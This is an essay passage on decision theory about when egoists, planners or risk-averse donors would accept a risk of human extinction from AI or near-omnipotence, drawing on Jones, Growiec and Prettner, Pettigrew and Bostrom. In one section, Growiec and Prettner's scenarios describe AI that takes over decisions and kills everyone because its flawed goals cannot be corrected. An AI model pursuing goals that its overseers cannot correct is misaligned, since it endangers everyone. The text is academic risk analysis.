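Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, published a similar puzzle in *The Lifespan Dilemma*, based on an argument by Wei Dai against unbounded utility. A person starts with an 80% chance of living for 10^(10¹⁰) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. Each trade they accept multiplies the chance of survival by 0.999999 and replaces the lifespan with 10 raised to the power of the old one. The usual kind of diminishing returns doesn't make the trades unattractive. Even if utility rises only with the logarithm of lifespan, the first trade raises it from ten billion to 10^(10¹⁰). After about 2.3 billion trades, the chance of survival is one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

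The story also shows what is wrong with non-transitive preferences. The customer pays a penny for the first trade, accepts the others because each seems better, and is then horrified by the result. The dealer offers to restore the original 80% chance for a second penny, and the customer pays. The customer is back where they began but two cents poorer, and the dealer can offer another series of trades.

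One way out is to refuse an arbitrarily chosen trade, on the grounds that human motives aren't coherent enough to determine a natural stopping point. Someone who does this has a timid preference at that point, and must admit that the trade they refused was no worse than the one they had just accepted. This seems tolerable for a person who would rather live than be perfectly systematic.

### Defending reckless preferences

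Some philosophers think we should accept recklessness. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that someone who rejects it must turn down attractive trade-offs and let their choices depend on remote events, including events in ancient Egypt. They must also either treat gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. In many cases they will even fail to rank two options as they already know they would if they learned more. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the argument about remote events against Russell's and Goodsell's objections and concludes that it remains compelling.

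Defenders can also question the intuition that reckless choices are mad, because people are bad at judging very large quantities. Russell and Isaacs, who oppose St Petersburg preferences, cite an experiment in which people were willing to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. If we can't feel the difference between those numbers, our sense that 10⁸⁰ years are hardly better than ten billion may be unreliable.

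Wilkinson is writing about moral value, however, and the case is weaker for personal utility. A second rescued child matters as much as the first, and it is hard to see why the millionth should matter less. It is much easier to believe a single person could run out of ways for life to get better. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical even of this, but they concede that a ceiling is more plausible for extra years of happy life than for other goods. The strongest reasons for recklessness therefore depend on a concern for everyone, which an egoist lacks. People who have that concern would also count everyone's death as a loss.

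### A bounded agent can still accept a high risk

The argument about extinction needs a large ratio between the utility of success and that of the status quo, and a bounded utility function can have one. Suppose extinction has a utility of 0, the status quo 10 and success 350, and no outcome can exceed 1,000. The ratio is 35, so the agent accepts any risk of extinction below 97.1%. An agent with unbounded utility and the same three values accepts the same risks, because no outcome of the project has a utility above 350.

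How much a utility ceiling limits the risks an agent will accept depends on how close the agent already is to that ceiling. If the status quo is worth a fraction c of the maximum possible utility, no prize can be more than 1/c times as good, and the agent will refuse any risk of 1 − c or more. An agent whose status quo is above half the ceiling will therefore refuse any risk of 50% or more, whatever the project offers, and one already at 90% of the ceiling will refuse any risk of 10% or more.

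The person in the earlier example gets a utility of y/(y + 100) from y more years of life. With fifty years left, they have a third of the maximum utility and would refuse any risk of death above two-thirds, even for a life of unlimited length. With one year left, they have about 1% of the maximum and would accept a risk of nearly 99%. A bad diagnosis would therefore make this person far more dangerous, even though their utility function is bounded and has not changed. An agent whose status quo is no better than death would accept any risk short of certain death for a chance at something better.

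Whether an agent accepts a high risk depends on how good the available prize is compared with the life the agent already expects. Unbounded utility is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting such a risk.

### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent can also keep unbounded utility and avoid the St Petersburg problem by ignoring very unlikely outcomes. The naturalist Buffon proposed this in 1777. He noted that a healthy man of fifty-six ignores the chance that he will die within a day, which mortality tables put at about one in 10,000, and suggested that everyone could disregard probabilities that low. Critics reply that people may be wrong to ignore such chances. The rule would also ignore every possible order of a shuffled deck of cards, since each has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, even though one of them must come up.

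The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a modern version, in which every decision has some threshold below which the agent may ignore a probability, though the threshold can vary between decisions. He argues that no practical rule can require infinite precision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this permits agents to ignore small chances but doesn't require them to. An agent that counted them all could still pay a fortune for a St Petersburg ticket without breaking any rule.

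Beckstead and Thomas construct a version that handles the deck of cards. Their agent sets aside the most extreme outcomes at both ends of a gamble, up to a fixed total probability, and uses them only to break ties. With a threshold of one in 100,000, the person at the deathbed would refuse the devil's offer after about 11,500 trades, when their chance of living through the night had fallen to about one in 100,000.

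Ignoring small probabilities does little to stop an agent from accepting a dangerous project. If the project has a 5% chance of success, no sensible threshold would let the agent ignore that chance. At a utility ratio of 35, the project's expected utility is 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 times that of the status quo, so the agent accepts a 95% risk of extinction. Buffon's threshold would stop the agent only if the chance of success were below one in 10,000.

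Ignoring small probabilities can even make matters worse, because extinction may be one of the improbable outcomes ignored. The decision-makers who each took a 3 in 1,000,000 risk had to find a benefit that outweighed it. If they followed Buffon, they would ignore the risk and proceed even for a trivial benefit. Smith's thresholds aren't meant to let anyone ignore the combined probability of half a million separate one-in-a-million events, but nobody is in a position to consider those events together when a different person makes each decision in a different century.

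### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Lara Buchak has developed the best-known alternative to expected utility theory, risk-weighted expected utility. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher named Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from each new species. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. The second has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but it seems quite reasonable for her to choose the first. On Buchak's theory, she may choose it because she gives more weight to the worse possible outcomes, even if the hundredth bird is worth as much to her as the first.

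The value of a gamble is the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r describes the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25%, and the agent is averse to risk.

In the simple extinction gamble, the worst outcome has a utility of 0, so the project is worth r(s) × U, where s is the chance of success and U its utility. With r(p) = pᵏ, the acceptable-risk threshold becomes 1 − (u/U)^(1/k), where u is the utility of the status quo.

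| Utility ratio | Expected utility (k = 1) | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.99% | 0.66% | 0.50% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 50% | 37.0% | 29.3% | 20.6% |
| 35 | 97.1% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 69.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 96.8% | 90.0% |

Squaring the chance of success therefore lowers the threshold from 97.1% to 83.1% at a ratio of 35, which is still high. The agent now needs about a 17% chance of success, where an expected-utility maximiser needs less than 3%. To bring the threshold down to 50%, k would have to be about 5.1, and the agent would value an even chance of a prize at less than 3% of the prize. Risk-weighting also doesn't remove recklessness, because if utility is unbounded, then for any positive value of r(s), some prize will be large enough to make up for it.

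It makes even less difference for tiny risks. With k = 2, accepting a 3 in 1,000,000 risk of death requires a benefit of about 0.0006% of remaining lifetime utility, twice as much as before. For someone with fifty good years left, that is about 160 minutes of life instead of 80.

Buchak's theory separates how good a prize is from how willing an agent is to gamble for it, so a utility ratio no longer just summarizes the risks the agent would take. A person could sincerely think that near-omnipotence would be 35 times as good as their present life and still refuse a 90% risk of death to get it.

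The chance of harmless failure also matters again. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of failing harmlessly and the utility ratio is 35. An expected-utility maximiser accepts up to a 9.7% risk of extinction. With k = 2, the limit is about 4.8%, so success has to be slightly more likely than extinction.

However, this caution can disappear when the agent considers a series of attempts instead of just one. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of success, an 8% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of harmless failure. With k = 2 and the status quo worth 1, a single attempt is worth 0.92² + 34 × 0.02² = 0.86, so the agent refuses. But a plan to keep trying until either success or extinction has a 20% chance of success and an 80% chance of extinction. It is worth 0.2² × 35 = 1.4, so the agent accepts. Critics of Buchak's theory often object to inconsistencies of this kind because they let other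 people exploit the agent by choosing how to present its options. Here the agent could reach the same result on its own by considering the whole series.

### Never risking everything

The Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, suggests a much stricter rule. If an agent applied it to everything it has, including its life, and counted extinction as zero, it would reject any risk of extinction, whether 97% or one in a trillion, however large the prize. This is because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

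Whether an agent crosses a road or stays in bed, it faces some risk of death. If every option carries such a risk, the rule gives every option a value of minus infinity and can't help the agent choose between them.

One could soften the rule by giving extinction a small positive value, but then the answer depends almost entirely on the number chosen, which the theory of betting does not determine. If the status quo counts as 1, success as 35 and extinction as 0.01, the agent accepts a risk of up to 44%. If extinction instead counts as one in a million, the limit is 20%.

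### When caution favours extinction

Risk aversion makes the egoist more careful because extinction is its worst possible outcome in the examples so far. From an impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might exist in future, an extremely long and miserable future may be worse than extinction. Pettigrew asks what a risk-averse person should do if they fear such a future but want the best possible one for humanity.

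His model has four possible futures. In the best, which has a probability of one in 100,000, ten billion people live wonderful lives at any given time for a billion years, for a utility of 10¹⁹. In the worst, which has a probability of one in 10 million, the same number suffer just as intensely for just as long, for a utility of −10¹⁹. Between them are a middling future, which is by far the most likely, and extinction within a century, which has a probability of 1%. A donor can give to a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or to one that raises it by the same amount by bringing about a peaceful, painless end to humanity.

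By expected utility, preventing extinction is clearly better, because it adds the equivalent of about a billion years of wonderful life. With k = 1.5, the order is reversed, and the donor should pay to hasten extinction. The long happy future now gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million, while the long miserable future gets about 15 in 100 million, despite being a hundred times less likely. Preventing extinction makes both futures more probable, and the added misery outweighs the added happiness.

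Someone with an exponent of 1.5, which isn't extreme, would be roughly indifferent between seeing 35 new birds for certain and having an even chance of seeing 100. Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't risk-averse may have to act as if they were. He imagines eight roped climbers whose leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous slope. Five would go on and three would turn back, although all of them care equally about the summit and about injury. He thinks the leader should turn back, because a decision that could harm other people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, so a donor acting on behalf of humanity might have to be cautious too, which in this case means favouring extinction.

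One objection is that a happy future contains more than pleasure. If art, science and knowledge add value of their own, and nothing adds equally to the badness of a miserable future, the case for hastening extinction is weaker. Pettigrew finds that at k = 1.5, hastening extinction is still better unless these goods multiply the value of the happy future by more than about 2.5. At k = 1.6, it is still better even if they multiply that value by eight.

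The probability of the miserable future is a weaker point, because it is a guess and the ranking depends mostly on it. If it were one in 100 million instead of one in ten million, preventing extinction would rank higher at k = 1.5. The ranking can also change if the charities spend some of their money on improving whatever future we get. At k = 1.5, a modest improvement in the odds of a happy future is enough to favour survival, but at k = 2 even a large improvement isn't enough.

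Others object to using risk-weighted utility for moral choices at all, because it can favor an option that goes against the preferences of everyone affected. In one of Pettigrew's examples, two people with different attitudes to risk both prefer one option, although the other is certain to produce more total utility. He replies that any plausible theory for maximizing total utility would also go against their preferences, including the expected-utility theory his critics prefer.

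Most people will probably take the conclusion as proof that one of the premises is wrong, as Pettigrew expects. He doesn't say which premise to reject or advise anyone to change their donations. The principle about the climbers seems the least secure premise in this setting. People who would turn back from a dangerous slope want to protect their lives, so ending their lives is a strange way to respect that wish.

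The mechanism can also affect an egoist who fears something worse than death. Suppose that extinction has a utility of 0, and that the status quo is a 99% chance of an ordinary life worth 1 and a 1% chance of a fate worth −50, such as decades of torture. The status quo then has an expected utility of 0.49, so if success is worth 10, an expected-utility maximizer refuses any risk of extinction above about 95%. A more cautious agent with k = 2 values the status quo at −50 + 0.99² × 51, or about −0.015. That is slightly worse than extinction, so this agent would accept the project whatever the risk of extinction.

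## How much extinction risk could greater wealth justify?

Near-omnipotence would presumably make its holder very rich, and wealth is the easiest of its benefits to measure. Economists have a standard formula for what extra wealth is worth to a person, and some have used it to calculate how much extinction risk would be acceptable in exchange for very fast growth. Their answers range from almost no risk to any risk short of certainty, depending largely on one number.

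### The utility of consumption

The formula concerns consumption, c, which is the value of the goods and services a person uses each year. The curvature, γ, says how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. When consumption doubles, one more dollar is worth half as much as before if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3. The utility function with this property is

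u(c) = a + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = a + ln c if γ = 1,

where a is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm.

Economists call this constant relative risk aversion, because a person's willingness to gamble a given percentage of their consumption doesn't depend on how rich they are. If a coin toss would double their consumption for life on heads and cut it on tails, someone with a γ of 1 would accept a cut of up to 50%. The limit is 66% at a γ of 0.5, 33% at 2, and 24% at 3.

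Utility has a ceiling only if γ is above 1. At a γ of 2, for example, utility is a − 1/c. As consumption, c, grows, 1/c shrinks towards zero, so utility approaches a but never reaches it. At a γ of exactly 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same 0.69 to utility, so utility rises slowly but without limit. At a γ below 1, each doubling adds more than the last. An economist who picks a γ of 2 has therefore assumed bounded utility, whether or not the axioms of decision theory require it.

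### Putting a value on being alive

To compare riches with extinction, we also need to know how much better ordinary life is than death. That depends on the constant a, which economists estimate from what people pay for safety. *The economics of human extinction*, a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh published by the Australian Treasury (2026), explains the method. If people will each pay $10,000 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, the "value of a statistical life" is 1,000 times as much, or $10 million.

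US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, as the economist Charles Jones points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he spreads the $10 million over the forty years that a typical 40-year-old has left, which makes a year of life worth $250,000. That is roughly six times average annual American consumption, which he puts at about $40,000.

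If we measure consumption in multiples of that average and give death a utility of 0, a year of ordinary American life has a utility of 6. When γ is 2, a is 7, because 7 − 1/1 = 6. Unlimited consumption would then raise utility from 6 to at most 7, so the acceptable-risk threshold is 1 − 6/7, or 14.3%.

The table shows the highest risk of death that someone consuming $40,000 a year would accept for a permanent increase in consumption. The last column is equivalent to $80 trillion a year, most of what the world produces.

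| γ | Twice as much | 10 times | 1,000 times | 2 billion times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.1% | 41.9% | 91.1% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 10.4% | 27.7% | 53.5% | 78.1% |
| 1.5 | 8.9% | 18.6% | 24.4% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 13.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

γ has little effect on how much extinction risk people would accept for a small improvement, but it matters more than anything else when the improvement is enormous, because people with a γ of 2 or 3 are already close to the upper limit of their utility.

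Unbounded utility alone doesn't make wealth worth a 97% risk. Accepting that risk requires a utility ratio of about 35. At a γ of 1, the person would need about 4 × 10⁸⁸ times the average American's consumption, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At a γ of 0.5, they would need about 10,600 times the average, or $424 million a year, which the richest billionaires can already afford. Hardly anyone would take a 97% risk of death to live like those billionaires, which suggests that few people have a γ as low as 0.5 over that whole range of consumption.

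### Jones's two models

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) examines how much risk a society should take with an AI that would make everyone richer but might kill them all. In the model, society decides in advance how many years to run the AI. Each year raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors enjoy their new level of consumption forever.

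Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of human extinction. This is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. That value starts at six years of consumption and rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and each year of life gives them more utility.

At a γ of 1, the value of a year of life reaches ten only when consumption has risen 55-fold. This takes 40 years of growth, and Jones calculates that the total risk of extinction is then about 33%. At a γ of 2, it reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57%, after 4.5 years and a total risk of 4%. At a γ of 3, society stops after 2.4 years, with a risk of 2%. The 33% figure is the risk that society would choose if it could stop whenever it liked. If it had to accept or reject the 55-fold increase as a whole, it would accept a risk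 of up to 40%.

These results are very sensitive to the annual risk. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, another year of AI is worthwhile only while a year of life is worth less than five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so society should never turn the AI on, even at a γ of 1. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

His second model avoids the problem by calculating the highest one-time risk worth taking. Without the AI, consumption grows at 2% a year. With it, consumption either grows at 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. The model discounts the future at 2% a year, half for impatience (after allowing for births) and half for each person's 1% annual chance of dying.

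For example, suppose γ is 2, so that utility in any year is 7 − 1/c. At a 2% discount rate, a constant 7 a year is worth 7/0.02 = 350 in total. We then subtract the discounted total of 1/c. This term starts at 1 and shrinks by 2% a year as consumption grows, and discounting reduces it by another 2% a year, so its total is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25. The status quo is therefore worth 350 − 25 = 325.

If the AI raises growth to 10%, the shortfall is only 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, and success is worth 341.7. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%. If consumption becomes infinite, the shortfall disappears and success is worth the full 350, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/350 = 7.1%. For infinite consumption, the general formula is

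highest acceptable risk = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g/d),

where v is the value of a year of life (6), g is the growth rate without the AI, and d is the discount rate. With a γ of 2, this is 1/7 × 1/2. The first factor is the 14.3% in the table above. The second halves it because people would be getting richer anyway.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% |
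| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

These figures assume that the AI doesn't change the death rate. Jones finds that the acceptable risks would be much higher if it also reduced mortality. At a γ of 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing and thinks it fits with economists' usual preference for a γ above 1. The implication may be a good reason not to give a government such a utility function, but an individual could still have one.

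### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and that takes over the important decisions. In the good scenario, the AI wants humanity to flourish and continues to want this, and economic growth rises from 1.75% a year to perhaps 30%. In the other scenarios, the AI kills everyone immediately, it kills everyone later because its goals turn out to be flawed and nobody can correct them, or rapid growth itself makes the world increasingly dangerous.

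The paper's next question is how much extinction risk a benevolent planner should accept. With a γ of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the planner would accept at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. (The paper once prints this as 0.0028%, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028.) If there is also a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would accept up to about a 1.2% chance that uncorrectable goals cause extinction after fifty years. If the annual risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would refuse the AI.

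The next table shows how these limits depend on γ. The second column gives the highest immediate risk the planner would accept, and the third shows how long humanity would have to survive for the planner to accept certain extinction afterwards. The last column gives the immediate risk recalculated with Jones's estimate that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, using the same growth and discount rates.

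| γ | Highest immediate risk | Minimum delay before certain extinction | Highest immediate risk, Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any below 100% | 20 years | Any below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 7.8% |

The second and last columns differ greatly once γ is above 1 because Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero where people consume just enough to survive, instead of using the value of a statistical life. Their results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times that subsistence level. At a γ of 1.5, current consumption therefore gives 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so even unlimited wealth could add very little.

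This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, which on Jones's figures would put the value of a typical American life at nearly $700 million instead of $10 million. If current consumption were only 100 times subsistence, the highest acceptable immediate risk at a γ of 1.5 would be 6.2%. Bounded utility explains why the acceptable risk stops rising as the possible gain in wealth grows. But the tiny percentages come from assuming that people are already almost as well off as they could be, and people's spending on safety doesn't support that assumption.

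Greater patience also raises the acceptable risk when utility has no ceiling and lowers it when there is one. When Growiec and Prettner reduce the discount rate from 3% to 0.2%, the acceptable immediate risk rises from 45% to 88% at a γ of 1, where utility is unbounded, but falls from 0.28% to 0.08% at a γ of 1.5, where it is bounded. Without a ceiling, the benefits of faster growth keep accumulating, so a more patient planner has more to gain. If there is a ceiling, ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to it, so AI would mostly get them there sooner. Jones likewise finds that at a γ of 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls towards zero as the discount rate does.

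### How curved is real people's utility?

Estimates of γ tend to put people close to the boundary between bounded and unbounded utility. *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (Chetty 2006) infers γ from how much people work. If money quickly lost its value as people got richer, a pay rise would lead them to work less. Chetty finds an average γ of about 1, and shows that γ could exceed 2 only if higher wages reduced working hours more sharply than they do. Growiec and Prettner cite this paper to support their γ of 1.5.

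The largest recent review is *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022), which appeared in a journal as *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025). It combines 1,021 estimates of relative risk aversion from 92 studies of how consumption responds to investment returns. The raw average is 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance, but researchers are more likely to publish large and statistically significant estimates. After correcting for this, Elminejad and colleagues find an average of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. Estimates for shareholders tend to be lower.

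They warn against treating an average of 1 as support for the logarithmic function. In the standard formula, γ also determines how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another, and evidence about that suggests a value closer to 3. No single γ seems to fit both kinds of choice. This is a problem for Jones's second model and for Growiec and Prettner's, because both use the same γ to value gambles and growth over time.

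Laboratory experiments suggest even less curvature. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combines 812 estimates from 166 papers and finds an average curvature of 0.33 for gains. But these estimates come from prospect theory, which measures gains and losses from a starting point and allows for people misjudging probabilities, so they aren't directly comparable with a γ for lifetime consumption.

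None of this evidence can show whether utility has a ceiling, because nobody has observed people choosing between $4 million a year and $4 trillion. Suppose two people would behave identically in ordinary life. The first has a γ of 1 up to $4 million a year and a γ of 2 beyond that, so their utility can never exceed 11.6, and starting from $40,000 a year, they would refuse any risk of death above 48%. The second has a γ of 1 at every level and would accept any risk short of certainty for a large enough fortune.

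The value of a year of life is also uncertain. Jones's 2025 paper puts average consumption at $56,000 instead of $40,000, which would make a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption and raise his estimate of the justifiable extinction risk from 7.1% to 9.1%. More seriously, the value of life is estimated from choices about small risks, which people handle inconsistently. If a life is worth $10 million, a penny would have been fair payment in the 1998 pill experiment, but about half of the people refused $220,000.

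The formula also fails for poor people. At a γ of 2, it implies that living on $5,700 a year is no better than being dead, though billions of people live on less and clearly want to keep living. It may describe Americans with near-average consumption reasonably well, but that gives us little reason to trust it at a thousand times that level.

### From a planner to an egoist

Jones's planner and an egoist with the same discount rate would accept the same risk, as they would for any benefit that everyone shares equally. How an egoist's choice differs from the planner's depends on how it would share the gains, how rich it already is, and how far ahead it looks.

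An egoist with sole control could keep most of the world's output. If γ is 2, this would raise the acceptable extinction risk only slightly, from 13.0% for a tenfold rise in everyone's consumption to 14.3%. If γ is 0.5, it would raise the acceptable risk from 42% to nearly 100%.

Many of the people likely to control a decisive technology are already rich. Someone who consumes $4 million a year would gain almost nothing from more money if their γ is 2, and would refuse any extinction risk above 0.14%. With a γ of 1, they would still accept a 61% risk for $80 trillion a year. Population averages are a poor guide here, because the decision may fall to a few people. Growiec and Prettner expect political leaders or heads of AI companies to make it, and think these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to risk.

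An egoist also doesn't care what happens after its death. Growiec and Prettner's planner, with a γ of 1.5, would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. An egoist who is sure to die within fifty years would accept extinction in year fifty-one in return for any benefit, however small.

Population growth, however, can sway a planner but not an egoist. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), the blogger harsimony lets AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk then ranges from 8% to 52%, depending on how the planner values additional people. harsimony also warns that a society that repeatedly accepts risks up to such a cut-off will eventually be ruined. Ruin isn't certain for an egoist who only wants more consumption and has a γ of 2. Its utility has a ceiling, so starting from average American consumption, it would accept a total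 risk of at most 14.3%.

Ordinary households may have more reason to refuse than either the planner or the egoist, because they could end up poorer even if everyone survives. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household that can't buy shares in the most valuable AI companies. If the household is sufficiently averse to risk and rapid automation cuts its income enough in the bad cases, it expects to lose from an AI boom that kills nobody, and may be willing to permanently give up some consumption to prevent it. If it could buy the shares, it would expect to gain. A planner who shares the benefits equally never faces this conflict between owners and everyone else.

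### Power is more than money

Consumption is a poor measure of near-omnipotence. The formula describes a person with fixed tastes who buys more and more goods. Extra money loses its value partly because many of the things people want most aren't for sale. A billionaire can't buy safety from every enemy, the power to reorganise society, or a mind capable of much greater happiness. Someone nearly omnipotent might have all of these and a far longer life.

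The economic models therefore limit only one reason for taking the gamble, the prospect of greater wealth. For someone with a γ of 2, a utility ratio of 35 means that the utility of a year of life rises from 6 to 210, and unlimited consumption would provide less than 1 of those 204 extra units. If such a person would accept a 97% risk of extinction, they must want near-omnipotence almost entirely for things other than wealth.

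## Could a vastly longer life justify a high risk of death?

A longer life can justify a much higher risk of death than wealth can. Jones points out that reductions in ordinary mortality are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Someone who already has all the money they could use gains almost nothing from more, but still loses by dying and gains by living longer.

### Halving the death rate

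In Jones's second model, AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year justifies a 4.9% risk of extinction if γ is 2. Suppose the same AI also cuts everyone's yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The status quo is still worth 325. If humanity survives, impatience and mortality together discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 2%, so a constant utility of 7 a year is worth 7/0.015 = 466.7. Subtracting a shortfall of 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 8.7 leaves 458. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325/458 = 29.0%.

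| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At a γ of 3, nearly all of the acceptable risk comes from the longer life. Even someone whom more consumption could not make any happier would accept a 25% risk, because cutting the discount rate from 2% to 1.5% makes a constant stream of utility a third more valuable.

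More patient people would accept a higher risk. By the same formula, an egoist with a γ of 2 and no impatience would accept a 52% risk. Jones also describes a planner who would accept a risk of over 90%, but that planner, unlike an egoist, counts the extra people who would exist because longer lives make the population grow faster.

### From 40 years to 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers a much larger gain. He asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if it might kill everyone but might also cure ageing. Because about 170,000 people already die every day, he compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition rather than to Russian roulette. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist.

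Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, everyone's death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stays there. At that rate, about 0.07% a year, people would live an average of about 1,400 more years (1/0.0007).

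If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is the same as x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

This is the acceptable-risk threshold for a utility ratio of 35, with years of life in place of utility. At a 97% risk, launching gives each person an expected 42 years, two more than they would otherwise have, even though everyone will probably die immediately.

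The general formula allows for differences in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ say how good a year of life is before and after.

| Remaining life after success | Same quality | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

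The exact length of the longer life hardly matters once it reaches many centuries, but it matters far more whether success brings centuries or only a couple of decades. Death rates for healthy people in their early twenties range from about 0.05% to 0.08% a year, which would put the highest acceptable risk of death between 96.8% and 98%.

The calculation also assumes that every launch either kills everyone or gives everyone the longer life. If half of the launches that didn't kill everyone changed nothing, the threshold would still be 94.4%. Allowing for outcomes worse than death lowers the threshold more, because a very long life could also be very bad. If one failure in ten led to 1,400 years of misery as intense as the happiness people hoped for, the highest acceptable risk of failure would be 88%. If every failure did, it would be 49%.

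### Waiting for a safer launch

The 97% figure applies only if the choice is between launching now and never launching. If safety research is reducing the risk, people can wait, although some of them will die before the launch.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Someone who waits one year has a 97.5% chance of surviving until the launch, which then has a 55% chance of success. Waiting raises their chance of reaching the longer life from 50% to 53.6%, so it is worthwhile. Once the risk has fallen to 15%, waiting another year would lower their chance from 85% to 84.3%, so they should launch.

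Bostrom derives the best waiting time as

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the initial risk and r measures how fast it falls. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r is −ln(1 − g). A negative answer means launching immediately. The formula is equivalent to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk is no higher than (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the rule.

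| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. They are longest when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

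If the agent can wait, the value of the longer life has little effect on the risk it accepts. When the risk falls by 10% a year, an agent that stands to gain a life of 1,400 years launches once the risk reaches 18.6%. Even if the longer life had infinite value, the agent would wait until the risk fell to 19.2%, because it would want the best possible chance of getting that life. An agent with unbounded utility would therefore behave much like one with a utility ratio of 35. It would accept a near-certain catastrophe only if it couldn't wait or if waiting wouldn't make the project much safer.

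### Impatience

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who discount the future at 3% a year simply because they care less about later years. They value a year of life a century from now at about 5% of a year now.

Discounting greatly lowers the acceptable risk of death in the now-or-never choice. The 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of 33, and the 40 years of ordinary life shrink to 18. The ratio between them falls from 35 to 1.8, which lowers the acceptable-risk threshold from 97.1% to 44%. The threshold is 61% at a discount rate of 1.5% and 32% at 5%.

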